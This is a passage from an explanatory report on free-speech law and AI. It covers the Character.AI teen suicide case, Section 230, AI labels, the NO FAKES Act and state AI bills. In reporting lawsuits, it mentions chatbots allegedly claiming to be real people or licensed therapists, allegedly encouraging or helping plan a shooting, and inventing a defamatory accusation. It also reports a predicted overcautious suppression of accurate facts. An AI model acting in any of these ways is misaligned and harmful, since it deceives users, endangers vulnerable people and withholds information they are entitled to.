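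Cohn's examples don't depend on a legislature having passed such a law. He is asking what would prevent one, and Conway's ruling offered no way to distinguish a companion chatbot's words from a research tool's. However, the examples support the user's right to information more than the developer's right to speak. A student denied a true account of the war loses that information whether or not the model's output expresses its developer's views. A court could therefore strike down such a ban without deciding that every chatbot reply is its developer's speech.

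### Harmful words or a defective product?

Courts have long refused to hold publishers and broadcasters liable for what their work allegedly led someone to do. In Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System (1979), a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had addicted a boy and led him to imitate it. Cohn also cites rulings in favor of NBC in 1981 and Time Warner in 1997, the latter over a rap recording. The judges in these cases feared that a duty to protect the most vulnerable people in an audience would leave everyone else with only bland material.

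Joel Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots are more like interactive services than public squares and have much weaker protection. His reason is that a chatbot, unlike a television program, answers one person and can respond to what that person has just disclosed. Cohn sees nothing new in interactivity. He compares a conversation on Character.AI to a choose-your-own-adventure story, or to talking with an impersonator dressed as a character from Game of Thrones, the series Sewell's main chatbots drew on. The comparison works for deciding whether the conversation is expressive, but less well for liability, since an impersonator who spent months in private conversation with a distressed child could also face questions about what he knew and did.

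Garcia's lawyers also sought to avoid the older cases by suing over the product's design. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. She let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Garcia also objected to the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "uhm".

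Barthold replies that books and films are products too, and that a chatbot's whole function is to talk. In his view, a state may regulate a chatbot's cybersecurity or energy use, but a rule about its output regulates speech. On the podcast, he objected that plaintiffs wanted to remove even a chatbot's "um", and Cohn agreed, adding that the plaintiffs found it too human.

They are right about the mannerisms, which are words. An age check is different, because a company can add one without changing any particular answer, although it may keep some people from using the service. Many claims fall between these two. As Dobson Santiago observes, if a company builds a system to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is what the system says to him. A judge can't tell from the label "product liability" whether a claim targets the chatbot's words.

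### Can protected speech still lead to liability?

Chatbot output can count as speech and still lead to liability, and Cohn's defamation argument depends on this. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, for the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons (2026) argues that the law can still punish chatbot output that falls outside the First Amendment's protection. Courts would look at each claim separately. Garcia, for instance, alleged that some characters insisted they were real people and that others posed as licensed therapists. Conway allowed a claim under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices to proceed. A court could treat those chats entirely as speech and still consider whether the company had deceived its customers.

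Barthold also says that plaintiffs might get past the First Amendment by showing that an LLM affirmatively facilitated a suicide, though he would make that hard to prove. Cohn said on the podcast that under ordinary tort law in most states, suicide generally breaks the chain of causation needed to hold someone else liable. But Conway found Garcia's allegations sufficient at that early stage because Character Technologies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

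A company might be able to win on causation, but Cohn wants courts to decide first whether the First Amendment applies, because a lawsuit can suppress speech before anyone wins it. In his brief, he warns that developers facing unpredictable litigation will remove ideas that might upset someone. That concern is reasonable when claims target ideas, but it is a less persuasive reason to end a case in which the plaintiff also alleges missing age checks and deception.

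### What happened after the brief?

Cohn's brief had no visible effect on the case. Other groups had also asked for an immediate appeal, including the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) and the digital-rights organizations Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). In early July 2025, Conway refused to accept any of the four amicus briefs, calling them unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Cohn acknowledged that trial courts seldom receive such briefs on a motion of this kind.

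The family opposed the appeal, saying that the speech questions might be important but would do little to advance the case (Mealey's *Family* (2025)). Conway denied the request in mid-July, reasoning that the case would go forward even if an appeals court reversed her (MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025)). This directly answered Cohn's argument that a ruling for the company might end the case. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, which does not bind other judges.

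Cohn had worried that an early ruling would shape the law for decades. So far, courts have taken up Barrett's questions more than Conway's answer. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court have relied on Barrett's concurrence in cases about social media algorithms. In August 2026, a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, refused to block the state's limits on personalized feeds because TikTok, Meta and YouTube had not shown that the limits were likely to violate the First Amendment (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). His decision concerns feeds of posts, not text that a model writes, but it shows that a company cannot count on heightened protection for everything its algorithms deliver.

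No court had given definitive guidance on chatbot output by July 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review column. Courts will have more chances to do so in suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated about a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability cases against the company. In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit, but his ruling was about whether to wait for a related state case (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

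Litigation over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University may test the speech question more directly. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Help with planning a crime is harder to defend as an exchange of ideas than a story or a song is.

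### Does Section 230 cover chatbots?

Even if the First Amendment allows a claim, a company might invoke Section 230, which limits liability for content supplied by others. Neither Cohn nor TechFreedom appears to have said publicly whether Section 230 covers the output of generative AI.

Cohn admires Section 230. His brief recounts how the Fourth Circuit read it broadly in Zeran v. America Online (1997), how hundreds of courts followed, and how the internet flourished as a result. He used this history to show why early rulings matter. On the podcast he said he feared that politicians would reject the good lessons of Section 230 when they wrote laws for AI. In testimony at a March 2026 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Liability or Deniability?* (2026), one witness instead blamed the statute for enabling unchecked harms.

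The legal dispute is about who supplies the content. A company can argue that its model resembles a search engine because it draws on text other people wrote and responds to a prompt the user typed. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot repeats a passage from someone else's website, and much weaker when it makes up an accusation, as ChatGPT did in Walters, because no outside author made that accusation. The magazine Reason treats the chatbot as the provider of the information, which would put its answers outside the shield.

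Cohn's First Amendment argument makes a Section 230 defense harder. In his brief, he calls an LLM "a product and transmitter of its developer's expression". If the developer helped create the output, it cannot easily claim that the content came entirely from someone else. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), relying on Moody to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230. A company can avoid this contradiction by relying only on its users' right to receive information, the argument Barthold puts first.

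AI companies and the plaintiffs who sue them both have reasons to avoid this question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that AI companies would rather win on narrower grounds than risk a ruling that denies them both Section 230 and First Amendment defenses. Plaintiffs who sue over a product's design hope to avoid both defenses. In a case against Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, a federal court held in 2022 that Section 230 did not bar a claim that the site had matched a minor with an adult, because the alleged defect came before the two users exchanged anything. In a chatbot conversation, there is no second user for the company to blame.

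## What does he say about AI labels, digital replicas and the wave of state bills?

Cohn opposes broad rules requiring labels on AI content, though he accepts that a label may harm speech less than a ban. He set out his reasons in the last part of his 2023 Senate testimony. His colleagues at FIRE and TechFreedom make the detailed arguments about digital replicas (computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness) and most state AI bills.

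### Labels on political ads

The testimony dealt with S. 1596, the Require the Exposure of AI-Led Political Advertisements Act, a federal bill that never became law. The bill would have required paid online ads to disclose any image or video footage made wholly or partly with generative AI.

Cohn expected courts to apply exacting scrutiny, so the government would need a sufficient interest to justify the label. The Supreme Court has accepted informing voters as such an interest, but Cohn reads those cases narrowly. He says they cover only disclosure of who gave money to a campaign, which helps prevent corruption, and who paid for an ad, which helps voters decide whether to trust it. He thinks the use of AI is no more relevant to a voter than the brand of computer or camera used to make an ad.

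That comparison is fair for an ad with an AI-generated picture of a sunrise, but much less so for a fake recording of a candidate, because learning that AI generated the footage tells viewers that the event may never have happened. That information is more useful if deepfakes are hard to detect, as Cohn argues elsewhere in the same testimony.

He also argues that the rule would require a label on nearly every ad, since editors use AI to correct color, reduce noise, remove background objects and write captions. Viewers would then learn nothing from the label. As he put it, "if everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure". Deceptive ads would also be harder to pick out, because harmless ads would carry the same label.

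Some of his examples may fall outside the bill, since correcting the color of footage does not obviously generate it, and a caption is not an image. But software that removes an object often has to generate what was behind it, and the words "in part" could cover that. A drafter could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring labels only on realistic depictions of things that never happened. Cohn leaves room for such a rule if the government can show a sufficient interest and drafts it very carefully.

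### Watermarks

John Coleman, a FIRE lawyer who had been counsel to the House Judiciary Committee for more than six years (FIRE, *John Coleman*), made a wider argument in FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* (2025). He objected to bills that would require disclosure regardless of what the content was about. His main example was Washington's HB 1170, which would require AI providers to embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a tool that detects it. Coleman argued that the bill did not address any specific problem, so a court could not say that it was tailored to one.

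Cohn treats required AI labels as compelled speech and relies on X Corp. v. Bonta, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision. A California law required social media companies to publish and report information about how they moderate content. The court held that the law was likely unconstitutional, although it accepted that the state had an interest in transparency.

The case helps him less than it seems to. The Ninth Circuit objected to reports in which companies had to explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. People disagree sharply about what belongs in those categories, but whether software generated an image is usually a plain question of fact. In FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), Coleman wrote that labels make people voice views they may not hold, but a "made with AI" label hardly expresses a view.

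Defenders of labels can also cite the Zauderer rule on factual statements in advertising. Coleman describes it as an exception for preventing consumer deception and uses country-of-origin labels on meat as an example. But in the 2014 case about those labels, the D.C. Circuit held that the government could require factual disclosures for other reasons too. A state could argue that a watermark similarly discloses a fact about a commercial product, the image generator.

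The problem with this argument is that the mark ends up on the customer's picture, which may be a political cartoon or a work of art. Zauderer was about advertising, and Coleman is right that no established exception clearly covers a label on all AI-generated expression. Still, a hidden mark interferes with a picture much less than the California satire disclaimer that Mendez rejected, which could fill the screen. A label also leaves the content available, and eight of the nine justices in Citizens United voted to uphold disclosure rules for political ads.

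Coleman doubts that labels would work. People who want to deceive can use tools from other states or countries, or fake a picture without AI. Viewers who have learned to expect a label would then be more likely to believe a fake without one, while honest users would come under suspicion because their work was labeled. Cohn worried that deceptive ads that comply with the law would get lost among the others, while Coleman worries about fakes whose makers ignore it. Both effects would depend on how viewers respond to labels, and neither Cohn nor Coleman offers evidence of that.

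### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn, would give everyone a federal intellectual property right in their own voice and visual likeness. A person could sue anyone who distributed an unauthorized digital replica or offered a product primarily designed to make such replicas. Platforms would have to remove unauthorized replicas, and one that made no good-faith effort to do so could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

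Cohn does not appear to have commented publicly on the NO FAKES Act. Coleman attacked the 2025 version in FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. He thought its exceptions for news, documentaries, history, biography, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody were too narrow to rely on. A news report could use a replica only if the replica was the subject of the story or materially relevant to it. The exceptions for documentaries, history and biography did not apply if the work gave a false impression that the person had really taken part. Coleman imagined a teacher who shows fourth graders an AI-generated Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, and then faces thousands of dollars in damages because the replica looks too real.

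He also objected to how far the right would extend beyond existing law. Most states already recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name or likeness, but it has traditionally covered commercial uses such as advertising and merchandise. The new right would also cover noncommercial expression. It could last up to 70 years after death, so a politician's heirs could object to how filmmakers portrayed him.

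TechFreedom mostly criticized the bill's removal rules. The 2024 version required platforms to take material down after a single report, and the person who posted it could get it restored only by going to court. Santana Boulton, a legal fellow at TechFreedom, predicted in *The NO FAKES Act Threatens Free Speech Online* that people would use reports to silence legitimate critics. TechFreedom's *Letter Re NO FAKES Act* (2024) added that ordinary speakers are unlikely to know whether an exclusion protects them and can't afford to find out in court.

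The sponsors addressed some of these objections in the version they introduced in May 2026, which added an exclusion for nonprofit libraries, archives and accredited nonprofit educational institutions when they are not seeking commercial advantage. The exclusion would probably protect Coleman's teacher, but it would not protect an independent filmmaker.

The new version also lets users contest a removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the procedure. The user must send the platform a notarized statement, under penalty of perjury, explaining why the material is lawful, provide an address and phone number, and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform sends a copy to the person who complained. If the platform chooses to restore the material, it must wait at least 14 days, and it must take the material down again if that person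 sues. A user who knowingly misrepresents the facts is liable for at least $25,000.

This is a real improvement, but it would do little for someone who posts an anonymous parody of a senator two weeks before an election. That person would have to tell the senator who they are, and the platform would restore the clip only after the vote, if at all. FIRE still opposes the bill. In June 2026, it joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in signing a letter, published by EFF, that called for narrower remedies.

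Supporters reply that the bill already protects free speech. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade group, stresses in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* that the bill expressly protects uses such as news reporting and parody, and that it covers every American, not only celebrities. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists endorsements from supporters including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Disney, YouTube and OpenAI. Blackburn presents the bill as a way to fight scams, which is a weak answer to FIRE because fraud law already covers them. The better argument is that existing law may miss some fakes. If someone clones a singer's voice and gives the recordings away, the singer's own recordings may lose their value even though there may be no fraud, defamation or advertisement.

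The First Amendment allows some claims of this kind. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act. But he was claiming control over a performance he had given and earned his living from. A right to stop realistic depictions of things a person never did is much broader, and it would be most useful to public figures who dislike how others portray them.

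The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, despite free speech concerns from senators in both parties, and formally reported it six days later, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. He worried about satire from sites like The Onion and about the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons answered that no other AI bill was as ready to pass. The bill had not become law by early December.

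### State bills and the ten-year moratorium

Counts of state AI bills depend on what they include. Early in 2025 Coleman wrote that there were hundreds, and by July the host of FIRE's podcast put the number above 1,000. Far fewer passed that year, about 100 measures in 38 states by the National Conference of State Legislatures' count.

Some bills were extremely broad. North Dakota's HB 1320, which failed, would have made it a crime even to possess a deepfake of someone without their consent. Coleman compared it to banning a realistic painting of a busy park unless everyone in it agreed. In 2026 he turned to chatbot bills, including proposals to require a warning in every conversation and to forbid training chatbots to give emotional support.

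On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years. A compromise to cut the period to five years collapsed. Blackburn, who had helped negotiate it, said in a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

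Cohn discussed the vote later that month, in the podcast episode where he also talked about Garcia. According to FIRE's *So to Speak podcast transcript*, he thought a large part of the case for the moratorium was the fear that companies facing 50 sets of rules would follow the strictest, so California or New York would set AI policy for the whole country. Large companies could afford to offer different versions in different states, but small ones would have to give everyone the version made for the strictest state, which he expected to be inferior.

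How far this would happen depends on the rule. A company can fairly easily show a warning only to users in one state. Training a separate model for that state is much harder, so Cohn's argument is strongest against laws that affect what a model learns.

Cohn was especially worried about laws that make developers liable for discriminatory effects. Barthold, the other guest, explained that rejecting an applicant because of race is disparate treatment, which is illegal whether or not the employer uses AI. Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups, even if nobody intended it. Cohn said that developers facing liability for such differences would make their models avoid anything that might seem discriminatory, including accurate crime statistics. A model asked to find new patterns would then work from incomplete facts, and its mistaken conclusions could end up in the data used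 to train later models.

This is a prediction, and Cohn gave no example of a law that had caused it. FIRE had raised a similar concern at the start of 2025 about a Texas bill known as TRAIGA, warning that developers would weaken their models to avoid any recommendation that someone might call discriminatory. But the version Texas enacted that June prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. The concern remains reasonable for laws that impose liability for discriminatory effects, particularly when they cover general answers to questions as well as decisions about jobs or loans.

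Even so, Cohn had reservations about handing the subject to Congress. Asked whether he still had doubts about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, he said he would "probably not" trust this Congress to write sane AI rules. He also found it unusual for Congress to forbid state regulation without replacing it with federal regulation. His caution fits his earlier work on S. 2770 and S. 1596, which were both federal bills. A national rule would save companies the cost of following 50 laws, but it would have to meet the same First Amendment tests, and speakers could not escape a bad one in any state.

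Cohn seems to have said nothing publicly about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, or about the safety laws that California and New York passed later. TechFreedom lists among its work an August 2024 Reason article, apparently about SB 1047, whose title warned that the bill threatened open-source innovation. FIRE came closest in its statement on TRAIGA, arguing that requiring developers to publish regular risk reports raises First Amendment concerns when the reports deal with a model's expressive output.

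### Preemption since the moratorium

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and preemption requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency authorized by Congress to preempt state law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

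Congress has tried again without success. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described it as covering state laws on AI development, which suggests that many deepfake laws would have survived. It also had the federal rules Cohn had noticed were missing in 2025, including twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

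Blackburn tried to combine preemption on a limited set of subjects with the NO FAKES Act, age verification and online protections for children. That package failed too, after Cruz told Trump over the summer that it could not pass the Senate. The NO FAKES Act would preempt only future state laws on digital replicas. Existing ones would remain, as S&P Global noted, including the 2024 Tennessee law that was one of the models for the act. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that this would not produce the uniform national standard the sponsors had promised.

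The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to remain, though they think a federal standard is now possible.
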